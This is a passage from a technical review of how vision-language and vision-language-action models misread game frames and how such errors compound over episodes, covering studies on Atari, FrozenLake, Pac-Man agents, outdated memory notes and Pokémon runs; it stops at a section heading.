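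Baghel and Chopra also conclude that models need the picture even when they have perfect coordinates. Models always did worse with true symbols alone than with true symbols and the frame, but the Breakout prompts printed in the paper differ in more than the picture. The version without a picture uses a different coordinate scale and adds strategy advice, including how to use the ball's velocity, although the sample list gives only the ball's position. Claude did at least as well with true symbols alone as with the frame alone in every setting, so the picture was not always the more useful of the two.

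Each score in the study comes from only two runs, so small differences mean little. The models also saw one frame at a time, with no record of earlier frames or actions, so even a model that read the frame perfectly could not tell whether the ball in Breakout was rising or falling.

### How much error a model can tolerate

In a separate test, Baghel and Chopra added random errors to the true coordinates that Claude and GPT-4o received:

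$$x' = x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma W), \qquad y' = y + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma H)$$

$W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the frame, and $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma W)$ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma W$. Each score is an average over ten runs of 300 frames, so this test is more reliable than the main one.

| $\sigma$ | Pong, Claude | Pong, GPT-4o | Breakout, Claude | Breakout, GPT-4o | Space Invaders, Claude | Space Invaders, GPT-4o |
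|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −2.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 53 | 86 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 57 | 43 |
| 0.2 | −2.2 | −3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 57 | 69 |
| 0.3 | −2.2 | −3.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 88 | 66 |
| 0.4 | −2.2 | −2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 52 | 62 |

The "low noise" setting in Baghel and Chopra's study, $\sigma = 0.1$, is a tenth of the frame. At the original Atari resolution, that means a typical horizontal error of 16 pixels, the full width of the Breakout paddle. In Breakout, Claude's score fell by 14% at this setting and GPT-4o's by 20%. The study's text describes a drop of roughly 30–40%, which the Breakout averages show only at $\sigma = 0.2$.

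Space Invaders shows no clear pattern. Claude got its best score at $\sigma = 0.3$, probably by luck, because the aliens are so densely packed that even random shots hit some. A misread position matters most when the action has to be precise.

The test drew a new error for every object in every frame, so the errors partly cancelled out over time. A real misreading is more likely to recur on similar frames, and a paddle that always appears too far left could do more harm than one that jumps around its true position.

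### When a program relies on the reading

A VLM that still has the picture can, at least in principle, override a bad list of coordinates, but a program can do so only if someone has written a check into it. Tong and colleagues tested this situation by having 13 VLMs write programs that played 16 browser games on their own, instead of having the VLMs choose each move.

The VLM first writes a short script to explore the game, and a second call summarises what happened. The VLM then writes a function that takes a frame and returns each object's position and properties. Next, it writes an interface that answers questions a player might ask, such as where the nearest obstacle is. Finally, it writes the strategy.

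Many errors began in the function that reads the frame. The models often guessed the colour range that would identify an object, for example by defining "yellow" as a particular range of hue, saturation and brightness. When the guess did not match the game's sprites, the function detected nothing, even if the objects stood out to a person. Some programs also put the red, green and blue values in the wrong order, which shifted every colour the function searched for. A function with either error repeats it every time the object appears.

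Small failures in reading could also disable the next stage. In Doodle Jump, where the player hops between platforms, the function written by GLM-4.6V got 85% of the required details right, but on unusual frames such as the game-over screen it returned an empty value instead of a description. The interface could not handle the empty value, so its functions crashed and it scored zero. In Knife Hit, 74% accuracy in reading led to 3% accuracy in the interface.

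An accuracy of 85% can be too low when a decision depends on many details. If it depends on ten, and the program gets each one right 85% of the time independently of the others, it gets all ten right only $0.85^{10}$ of the time, or about 20%. This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a strategy may not need every detail.

Tong and colleagues then measured how much the final strategies depended on correct readings. They normally gave each strategy a correct reading function and interface written by people, but for this test they replaced both with the model's own versions.

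| Model | Accuracy of reading | Accuracy of interface | Strategy score with correct code | Strategy score with the model's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.793 | 0.576 | 0.255 | 0.013 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.600 | 0.052 |

A strategy score of 0 means matching the worst tested model on each game, and 1 means matching the best. Both models lost more than 90% of their score. The swap replaced the interface as well as the reading function, so misreading the frame does not account for all of this loss.

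Tong and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 Plus play step by step, looking at a new screenshot before each action. It scored 0.357, about seven times the 0.052 it got from a program that used its own code to read the screen. They instead compare 0.357 with 0.600, but they acknowledge that the programs behind the higher score had access to correct readings, so that comparison is not on equal terms. Looking at each new frame probably makes the agent less fragile than code that has to anticipate every screen in advance.

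Correct readings did not guarantee good play either. The most common failure in the last stage was a program that ran without errors but followed a useless strategy, such as a Snake player that ignored the growth of its own body. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores may understate what current systems can do.

### Models that output actions directly

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs a command, often a set of numbers for controlling a robot, and may never describe the frame in words. When the command is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model misread the frame or chose a bad action. Converting the numbers to game actions adds another source of error.

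*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MultiNet v0.2, a benchmark built on Procgen. Procgen is a collection of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. The models were three VLAs trained on robot data (OpenVLA, Pi0 Base and Pi0 FAST) and two VLMs (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). None of the five had been fine-tuned on Procgen.

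The models had to predict an expert's next action from frames of recorded expert play, rather than play themselves. A different move that would have worked equally well therefore counted as a mistake.

GPT-4o and Pi0 FAST often produced invalid actions, in more than 80% of cases for some games. For the VLMs, these included replies in the wrong format, such as lists of probabilities that did not add up to 1. OpenVLA produced no invalid actions only because the researchers' code forced its output into the valid range.

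Valid actions were rarely right. OpenVLA matched the expert most often, but its best result was only about 27%, in the game CoinRun. Guruprasad and colleagues also calculated recall for each action, the share of the expert's uses of that action that the model predicted, and averaged it over all the actions in a game. OpenVLA again had the highest average, typically 9–12%, which is about what a model would score by always pressing the same button. Most of the games have nine or ten actions, so such a model would score 100% on one action and zero on the rest, an average of 10–11%.

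The models favoured a few actions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often predicted "right", perhaps because many Procgen games move in that direction. OpenVLA favoured "do nothing", largely because of how its output was converted into game actions rather than the picture. It outputs numbers centred on zero, which the researchers rescaled to the game's range of action numbers and rounded. The middle of that range is usually action 4, which means "do nothing", so outputs near zero usually become that action.

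A small numerical error can also produce an unrelated action in Procgen, where action 4 means "do nothing", 5 means "up" and 6 means "right and down". For a robot arm, by contrast, 0.5 and 0.6 are similar movements.

These results are weak evidence of whether the models misread the frames. The Pi0 models also normally receive information about the robot's joints and pictures from several cameras, and the researchers had to fill these inputs with zeros. Guruprasad and colleagues also suspect that the dataset labelled some invalid expert actions as "do nothing", which may have biased the recorded answers. MultiNet mainly shows that a model can fail at the final step, when its output is converted into a command, regardless of what it has seen.

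### Impossible actions despite perfect perception

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that some VLAs will produce impossible actions even if they perceive the scene perfectly. They define a function $f_{\text{phys}}(s, a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ respects the physical and environmental constraints in state $s$, and 0 if it does not. An action hallucination is an action for which the function equals 0, such as moving an arm through a table. Its probability is

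$$H(s) = \Pr_z\big[f_{\text{phys}}(s, \pi(s, z)) = 0\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $z$ is random noise, which allows the policy to produce different actions in the same state.

Soh and Lim also define a plan hallucination as a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or fails to reach the goal. This differs from a visual hallucination because the definition does not mention what the model reports about the image. A FrozenLake route that ends in a hole is a plan hallucination even if every move is legal.

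Their main argument concerns VLAs that turn random noise into continuous movements, as many recent ones do. Suppose a robot has to pass a kitchen island and can go left or right but not straight ahead.

1. Some noise value makes the policy go left, and another makes it go right.
2. Changing the noise gradually from the first value to the second changes the action gradually too, because the policy is continuous in the noise and can't jump.
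3. The action must therefore pass through the directions in between, which lead into the island.
4. If one noise value leads into the island, so do the values very close to it. Together they form a region that the random noise has some chance of hitting.

The policy will therefore sometimes drive into the island, even if it has the island's exact location. More training data can't reduce the probability of this to zero as long as the policy is continuous and still uses both routes.

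Suppose the steering value is $a = Lz$, where $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A value of −1 or less steers safely past the island on the left, a value of 1 or more steers safely past it on the right, and anything in between causes a collision. The probability of a collision is $P(|z| < 1/L)$, which is about 38% for $L = 2$, 8% for $L = 10$ and 0.8% for $L = 100$. A larger $L$ makes the policy switch more sharply between left and right, which lowers the probability of a collision but never brings it to zero.

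Soh and Lim prove a general version. If there are $M$ separate groups of safe actions and the policy can't change faster than $L$ as the noise changes, then

$$H \geq \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + W/L\big) - p_i\Big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing an action from group $i$, $W$ is half the minimum distance between groups, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The minimum rises with wider gaps and smoother policies. (Their full theorem only limits $L$ for typical noise values and subtracts a small correction for the rest.) In the steering example, the true probability equals this minimum exactly.

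They describe a second problem that arises even when the safe actions form one connected group. In their model of grasping a mug, an action has seven dimensions, but the ideal grasps form a two-dimensional surface. Halving the permitted error shrinks the safe region by a factor of about $2^5$, or 32, so the policy has to concentrate its actions about 32 times more densely to remain as reliable. Generating an action in many small refinement steps, as diffusion models do, makes this easier.

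A policy can avoid the first problem by always going left, which is safe but gives up the other route. It can also make a discrete choice between left and right before generating the movement. The argument no longer applies in that case, because a discrete choice is a jump. If a separate planner makes the choice, whether it is right depends on that planner.

The proofs show that the probability is above zero, but not how often real robots fail for this reason. Soh and Lim tested the ideas only on small artificial problems. In one, safe actions formed parallel strips in a plane, and the rate of invalid actions rose roughly in line with the number of strips the policy covered.

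The argument applies to steering, robot arms and other continuous controls, but not to a VLM that plays FrozenLake by choosing one of four words. Pi0 Base on Procgen falls between these cases, because it generates a continuous number that the harness rounds to a button. If it sometimes produces 2 for "left and up" and sometimes 7 for "right" in the same situation, it will also sometimes produce numbers in between, which round to legal buttons, such as "do nothing", that may suit neither plan.

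## How errors build up over an episode

A model that picks the right move 95% of the time can lose most of its games or win nearly all of them, depending on whether its errors repeat, whether the player can recover from them, and whether the agent carries them forward in its memory.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Take the fourteen-move FrozenLake route, and suppose the model has a 5% chance of choosing wrongly at each move, independently of the other moves. The chance of an error-free run is

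$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

Retrying helps a great deal here. The chance that at least one of five attempts is error-free is $1 - 0.51^5$, or about 96%.

A systematic error, by contrast, can make every attempt fail. Suppose every safe route on an 8 by 8 map crosses one particular cell, and the model always reads that cell as a hole. It reads the other 63 cells correctly, an accuracy of 98.4%, but it will never plan a working route. The standard FrozenLake map has no such cell between the start and the goal, but the 4 by 4 map that GPT-5 misread in the earlier example has five in a row.

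Testing a model once per map doesn't distinguish random errors from errors that repeat on every attempt. A model that always misreads a crucial cell on 51 out of 100 maps and makes no mistakes on the other 49 would have a first-attempt success rate of 49%, the same as the model with random errors. After five attempts per map, its success rate would still be 49%.

Real models make both kinds of error. In their Pac-Man study, Wang and colleagues had their trained model transcribe 24 screenshots three times each, with some randomness in its output. It got 37,797 of 37,800 cells right, but the three errors were in different transcriptions, so 3 of the 72 maps were wrong. When the model always chose its most probable output, all 24 maps were correct. The errors came from the random sampling, so another attempt would probably have fixed them.

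Retrying did not help with two other screenshots, both of starting maps that the model had already failed to read. The researchers tried each one again with the most probable output and four random samples, but neither taking the first valid answer nor combining the answers gave a correct reading of either map. Two images are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they show why a harness can't rely on retries.

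### Fatal mistakes and reversible ones

The 49% figure counts every wrong move as a failure, which is too harsh for FrozenLake. On the route along the top and right edges, the player is next to a hole for only two of the fourteen moves, and only a step left is fatal there. Elsewhere, a wrong move bumps the player against the edge of the map or puts it on safe ice.

If each wrong move is equally likely to be in any of the other three directions, the chance of falling into a hole on this route is about $2 \times 0.05/3$, or 3%. A player that recognises its new position and carries on should reach the goal around 97% of the time. With the discount factor that Merler and colleagues used, stepping back and then forward again reduces the reward by only about 2%.

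A harmless mistake can ruin an episode just as a fall can if the model keeps repeating it. For example, the model might choose "up" in the top row because it misjudges where the player is. The player stays put and the next frame looks almost the same, so the model is likely to choose "up" again. Each attempt does no damage but uses up one of the episode's 200 moves. An agent that remembers its failed moves could break out of this loop if its memory is correct.

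### The compounding-error bound

A classic result on imitation learning, the family of methods that includes behavioural cloning, shows how much a small error rate can cost when the learner can't recover. Ross and Bagnell proved the result in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it as

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert that the learner copies, $\hat{\pi}$ is the learner, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ is the learner's chance of choosing differently from the expert at a step. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

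The square comes from the cost of getting lost. The probability that the learner makes its first error at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it earns nothing from then on, it loses $H - t + 1$ steps' worth of reward, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in one of 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

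The learner struggles to recover from mistakes because it has trained only on situations the expert reached. An expert driver's recordings contain few examples of a car halfway into a ditch, so a policy that copies them learns little about getting out.

The bound assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the reward per step has a fixed maximum (here 1), and that $\epsilon$ describes errors in the situations the expert visits. It is an upper limit, and the reward actually lost can be far lower, as FrozenLake's edge route shows. But in some environments the compounding is unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs a worst case in which even methods that let the learner query the expert during training, such as DAgger, can't improve on behavioural cloning.

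The result applies directly to a VLA trained on recorded play, but only by analogy to a frozen VLM, which receives no further training on the game. A frozen VLM was never trained to imitate an expert at FrozenLake, so there is no set of expert situations on which to measure $\epsilon$. There is also no particular reason to expect its error rate to jump when the player leaves the best route, since its training data may well include advice about getting unstuck.

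The analogy is closer when the model's own output becomes part of its input. After a mistake, the prompt may contain a false description of the board, a plan based on that description and a record of failed moves. The model then has to act on a history that a competent player would never have produced.

### One misreading that rewrites the map

The Pac-Man agent built by Wang and colleagues shows how this happens inside a harness. In their notation, the agent updates its memory at each step by

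$$m_t = U(m_{t-1},\ z_t,\ e_t)$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the previous memory, $z_t$ is the model's reading of the new screenshot, $e_t$ is feedback from the game, and $U$ is the update rule. An error in $z_t$ lasts for one step if the next reading replaces it. If $U$ writes it into $m_t$, it can last for the rest of the game.

In one reported case, the harness prompted the model for the characters' positions. The model located Pac-Man correctly but listed five ghosts in a game with four, so the harness rejected the whole answer. It then fell back on a reading of the full map, which placed Pac-Man at [17, 17] instead of [17, 16].

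The agent had correctly stored a wall at [17, 17]. Then a reading wrongly placed Pac-Man there, and the update rule changed the wall to floor because Pac-Man can only stand on floor. The next reading placed Pac-Man correctly, but the rule did not restore the wall, so the agent kept planning routes with a map that showed a gap where there was none.

The misreading would have done little harm if the update rule had not let a moving character's estimated position overwrite a fixed wall. Wang and colleagues later stored walls, pellets and characters separately. The player's position and the set of pellets then stayed correct in two test windows of 64 and 57 steps. Separate storage protects a correct map from later errors, but it would also preserve any errors in the initial map.

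This is a single case, and the same scene contained an unexplained fault in the game, a ghost overlapping a wall. The case shows how an error can persist, but not how many games the agent lost that way.

The agent's memory of the pellets shows more clearly how errors accumulate. In the earlier version of the harness, the feedback indicated that Pac-Man had eaten something but not exactly where. Over three recorded games of 64, 173 and 168 steps, the list of remaining pellets was wrong in 0, 80 and 159 frames. With more precise feedback and a revised update rule, the list was correct in all 405 frames. The researchers made both changes at once. They replayed the same actions, so the comparison measures the accuracy of the memory but not the effect on play. The errors came more from ambiguous feedback than from misread images, so a memory can go wrong without a visual hallucination.

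### Correct positions without motion

Even a perfect list of the positions in a Pac-Man screenshot leaves out which way each ghost is moving. A single frame doesn't show this, because the ghosts' pupils in this version of the game point towards Pac-Man, not in their direction of travel. It also doesn't show how long a frightened ghost will stay harmless.

Wang and colleagues examined 431 states from four complete games. The agent had the player's position and all the pellets right in every state, but in 291 it lacked the heading of at least one active ghost. The harness's safety check, which predicted the ghosts' movement a short way ahead and rejected risky moves, rejected every move it tested in 292 states.

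The researchers then replaced one kind of information at a time with the truth from the game engine.

| Information corrected | States in which the check rejected every tested move |
|---|---|
| None | 292 of 431 |
| Exact pixel positions of ghosts | 292 of 431 |
| Headings of ghosts | 92 of 431 |
| Both | 93 of 431 |

Correct headings removed about two thirds of the complete rejections, while better positions made no difference. In the 321 states where the agent had located all four ghosts unambiguously, correct headings cut complete rejections from 190 to 1.

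The check also rejected a move when it lacked the heading of any active ghost, even one far away, so a rejection did not necessarily mean the move was dangerous. The tested states came from four games on one map, and many were nearly identical to the ones before them. The researchers did not replay the games with the corrected headings, so the test shows what information the check needed but not how many games that information would have saved.

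Missing motion can also make a fatal move look safe. In a separate review of 24 recorded deaths, the check had classified the chosen move as safe in ten. With the true game state, it would have approved none of them.

Showing the model two successive screenshots did not solve the problem. In a small test on twelve states from one game, the model gave a definite heading for 21 ghosts that the researchers could match. It answered "up" every time and was right twice. Subtracting the model's own position readings from one frame to the next gave the right direction in 23 of 27 cases, so the readings evidently contained enough information to work out most headings. However, this method measures past movement, and a ghost may turn at the next corner.

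### Memories that were true when the agent stored them

A correct memory can become false when the world changes. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this on randomly generated 8 by 8 FrozenLake maps. Each agent started with 64 notes, one per cell, such as a note that cell (2,5) was safe ice. The researchers then turned some safe cells into holes and some holes into safe ice, always leaving a route to the goal.

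In the main condition, the changes were clustered and made nine of the 64 notes (about 14%) false. At every move, the agent also received the complete, current map as text, so it had all the information it needed, along with some older notes that contradicted the map.

Each model played 250 episodes with no notes, 250 with the outdated notes and 250 after a filter had removed notes that conflicted with the current map. To filter the notes, the same model compared them, ten at a time, with the map and marked the outdated ones. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a hole.

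| Model | No notes | Outdated notes | Filtered notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

With outdated notes, GPT-4o fell into a hole 2.7 times as often as with no notes, and its success rate halved from 28.8% to 14.4%. Filtering the notes removed most of the extra deaths, but having no notes was still slightly safer for every model. Memory could hardly have helped in this test, because the current map was always visible. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings would lose more by discarding its notes.

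Sun and Zhang also found that GPT-4o's fatal runs with outdated notes lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful runs. They took this as a sign that the notes sent it straight into holes. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because reaching the goal takes at least fourteen moves and the agent can die at any point before that. A better comparison is between Claude's fatal runs, which lasted 7.8 steps on average with outdated notes and 16.1 with none. The outdated notes do seem to have made it die sooner.

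Perfect filtering would have helped GPT-4o little more. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, its success rate changed by no more than two percentage points. It still chose fatal moves when none of its notes were false, so the problem is partly poor planning, which also appeared in FrozenLake without any memory.

When Sun and Zhang replaced the text map used earlier in this experiment with a picture, some models could no longer identify outdated notes. The picture should have been easy to read, with light-blue ice, near-black holes and the coordinates printed in every cell. Qwen identified outdated notes almost as well as with text, with an average F1 of 0.887, so the picture was readable. GPT-4o's F1 fell by 0.598, and GLM-5.1's fell by 0.830 to 0.067.

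GLM's errors suggest it did not use the image at all. It marked "safe" notes as outdated 4.5% of the time when the cell had become a hole and 5.0% of the time when it was still safe. For Claude the figures were 92.5% and 1.4%. GLM's explanations were nevertheless fluent and never hedged, and they often described cells that were not in the picture.

A filter can't help if the model that runs it doesn't use the image. In a small trial of navigation from pictures (30 episodes per condition), filtering gave no consistent benefit. Qwen succeeded in 77–97% of episodes with or without filtering, while no other model got above 43% in any condition.

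### Pokémon as a case history

Pokémon games require thousands of decisions, and most wrong moves are reversible, so a run can continue for weeks while false beliefs build up. The published runs are not controlled experiments, because the developers changed the harness between runs and sometimes during them, and the help it gave varied greatly.

| Model and game | Help from the harness | Result |
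|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red (2025) | Data from the game's memory, such as coordinates, and an overlay on the screen | Did not finish |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue (2025) | Game data as text, an automatic map, route and puzzle helpers, and a critic | Finished in 813 hours, then in 406.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Red | Labels on characters and items, and notes | Both got stuck in Victory Road, a cave near the end |
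| Claude Opus 4.7, Red (2026) | Marked walkable tiles, notes, a zoom tool, saved screenshots and longer button sequences | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed (2026) | Raw screenshots, with no map, navigation aid or game data | Finished |

David Hershey, an engineer at Anthropic, built the first of these to study how Claude handles very long tasks, as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed repeatedly during the public run. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes Hershey as saying that Claude was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all". It tried to walk into walls, although it could get its coordinates from the game's memory. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that it also needed an overlay to make sense of the pixel art and had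 to work out its position again after every move.

*Research Notes*, a developer's account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, describes a similar problem. Claude used a navigation tool badly because it did not know which tile was which. The developer then let the models save labels at map coordinates, such as where a door led, and printed these labels on later screenshots. This brought an immediate but small benefit, as Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team.

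#### Gemini and false entries in its context

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but mostly without reading the screen. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the run, which the independent developer Joel Zhang set up. Gemini struggled to use the Game Boy's raw pixels, so the harness translated the game's internal data into text. It recorded the type of every explored tile and how often the player had visited it. It also used two more copies of Gemini, with specialised prompts, to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

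For part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and Gemini played roughly as well as before. The run is therefore a poor test of whether the model could read pixel art. It is more useful as evidence that false beliefs can accumulate even when the harness supplies correct positions.

One such belief came from another game. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes he wants a special item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini spent many hours looking for it.

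A belief like this is hard to remove once it is recorded in several places. The harness kept a list of goals and replaced the detailed history with a summary every 100 turns, so a false statement could remain in both the goals and the summary after the evidence behind it was gone. The *Gemini 2.5* report calls this "context poisoning" and says it could take a very long time to undo. In one example, Gemini kept walking in and out of a house in the hope that a guard elsewhere would move.

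Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini reviewed the play to point out hallucinations, but its reviews sometimes caused fixations. It had the same context as the player, including the false entries, so it was hardly an independent check.

For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to act as if it were new to the game and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Several hallucinations from other Pokémon games did not recur, but the instruction may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few critical points, according to the report. This run took half as long as the first. Zhang had also finished developing the harness by then, and Google had updated the model, so the shorter time can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

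#### Claude's missing switches

More of the visual problem remained in Claude's later runs on Pokémon Red. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a detailed account by people who followed the runs, describes how Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 reasoning steps in one office building, compared with 29,000 for everything before it. The model needed a key card that was lying on the floor. It often failed to notice the card, and when it did, it frequently dismissed the card as an irrelevant character, even though the harness labelled such objects.

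Opus 4.5 then took 112,000 steps to get through a mansion with switches and moving barriers. It could not work out which switch positions opened which barriers, and it kept writing its mistakes into its notes.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. According to the account, they got stuck because neither model could see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle only by pushing a boulder onto every tile it could reach.

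A viewer's comment under the same account disputes this. The commenter recalls that Opus 4.6 detected that the tile looked different but usually misidentified it as an item or a floor decoration. The commenter also recalls that it once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If that is right, the model saw the tile but failed to interpret it correctly and to retain what it had learned. Both versions rely on people's observations of a long stream, and nobody seems to have tested Opus 4.6 on isolated pictures of the switch.

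Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Its harness had a new tool for zooming in on parts of the screen, but the model could see the switches without it. Another new tool let it save screenshots, which once helped it correct a mistake. It had walked past a Pokémon Center, taking it for a shop because of its blue roof. When it later found a building labelled "Mart", it checked the saved screenshot and concluded that the earlier building was probably the Center. A written note saying "shop" would have recorded the mistake without the visual evidence that helped correct it.

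The model was also lucky to have thrown away an item that teaches a move for escaping from caves. Earlier versions had used that move when confused in Victory Road, which reset the puzzles each time. But the developers had removed some of the help those versions received, including a critic. Nobody reran the older models with the new harness, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the model.

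*On getting unstuck*, a commentary on the run, asked Opus 4.7 what these failures had in common. The model answered that it had written down false beliefs and then acted as though they were true. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, especially when it concerns earlier versions of itself, but the notes in the runs fit this explanation.

#### Fable 5 and the value of a walkthrough

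In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red, using only raw screenshots. This shows that a VLM can finish a long pixel-art game without help reading the screen. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools.

Anthropic's vision-only Pokémon run doesn't show that the model read every screen well, because memory of the game can make up for a misread frame. For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze repeated the run as far as the first badge with a similar harness. In the log, Fable 5 wrote down which town to visit and what to collect there 141 turns before the game introduced the item. It had evidently learned the plot from text on the web.

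A follow-up, qingze's *The Brave Wanderer*, tested the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026, which was probably almost absent from the model's training data. The model received one screenshot and its own notes each turn, and both runs stopped after 2,000 turns.

| Measure | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5–3 | About 0.7–1 |
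| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Text written | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |

The model made about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar game. It wrote "blocked" 3.4 times as often, but it also wrote 80% more text, so the rate per token only about doubled. The number of times it wrote "blocked" is a rough guide to how often the player hit an obstacle, since the harness could not record collisions.

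The clearest failure built up over more than 1,500 turns. On turn 456, the model described a building in the town centre as "PokeCenter-like" and walked past it. On turn 1,570, it accepted a task and noted that the person it needed was in that town's Pokémon Center, but it went back to its starting base. By turn 1,968, it was still guessing in its notes at how to reach the Center. The model had recognised the building correctly on turn 456 but had no lasting record of its location.

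Unfamiliar artwork probably doesn't explain this, since part of the fan-made game takes place in a warehouse from FireRed itself. But the fan-made game's maps may have been harder, and there was only one run of each game. qingze proposes a better-controlled test in which the model plays FireRed with its map secretly rearranged, so the artwork would still be familiar but the memorised directions would be wrong.

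## When the model advises a learning agent

An agent can delete a false note it has written, but a false belief from a VLM adviser can enter a learning agent's policy and remain after the advice stops. Merler and colleagues relied on rewards to correct such beliefs. Their FrozenLake experiment is consistent with this idea but barely tests it. A larger study by the same three researchers and two colleagues does test it, with less reassuring results.

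### When the learner gets advice

The harness measures how undecided the learner is by the normalised entropy of its policy:

$$\hat{H}(s) = -\frac{1}{\log |\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The result is 0 if the learner is certain and 1 if all actions are equally likely. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12. Merler and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, so the learner could get advice at 0.92 but not at 0.12.

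Even above the threshold, the harness used the VLM's advice only 10% of the time and otherwise let the learner choose. It also stored the VLM's answer for each picture and reused it when that picture reappeared. This saves time, but it can turn a single mistake into a systematic error, because the harness doesn't query the VLM about that picture again.

The 10% rule limits the damage from bad advice. Suppose the learner has no preference among the four moves and only one is right. Without advice, it picks the right move 25% of the time. Good advice raises this to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25$, or 32.5%, and bad advice lowers it to 22.5%. The learner therefore keeps trying the right move even when the stored answer is wrong.

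Entropy measures how undecided the learner is, not whether the VLM knows the answer. A learner that is confidently wrong has low entropy, so it gets no advice. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) instead weights a text model's advice by that model's uncertainty.

### What the FrozenLake experiment showed

Gemma 3 4B never reached the goal alone, although it had probably seen the game in training. Without advice, some of the learners that Merler and colleagues trained converged quickly after a lucky start, while others stayed near zero for the whole run. With advice, all five learners reached a nearly perfect score. The main benefit was reliability, since they learned only slightly faster on average.

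Five runs is a small sample. If three unguided runs failed and no guided ones did, a split that lopsided would occur about 8% of the time even if advice made no difference. The experiment also had no random-advice control, so some of the benefit may have come from a change in how the learner explored rather than from the VLM's interpretation of the images.

The harness stopped sending new queries after about 18,000 of the 500,000 steps, when it had stored about 120 answers. Merler and colleagues took this as a sign that the learner could act confidently without help, but new queries would also stop if the learner were still using the stored answers.

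Rewards are least likely to correct bad advice at the start of training, when the learner uses advice most. The learner can't use rewards to tell good advice from bad until it has reached the goal at least once. After that, it can estimate how valuable each position is, and a fall from a promising position counts as a loss.

### How an adviser that always fails can still help

A simple model shows why a hopeless player can be a useful adviser. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten correct choices in a row, each among four options, and any mistake ends the episode. The adviser is always right about nine of the choices and always wrong about the tenth. A learner that has not yet learned anything follows the advice with probability $k$ and otherwise chooses at random. Its chance of reaching the goal in one attempt is

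$$(0.25 + 0.75k)^9 \times 0.25(1-k)$$

| Share of advice followed | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 550 |
| 87% (the best value) | 1 in 77 |
| 100% | 0 |

The vision-language model never reaches the goal on its own because it makes the same mistake every time. An agent that follows most of the model's advice reaches the goal thousands of times as often as one that explores at random. An agent that follows all of the advice never reaches the goal, so it never gets the reward that could correct the mistake.

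### SAGE: copying the advice

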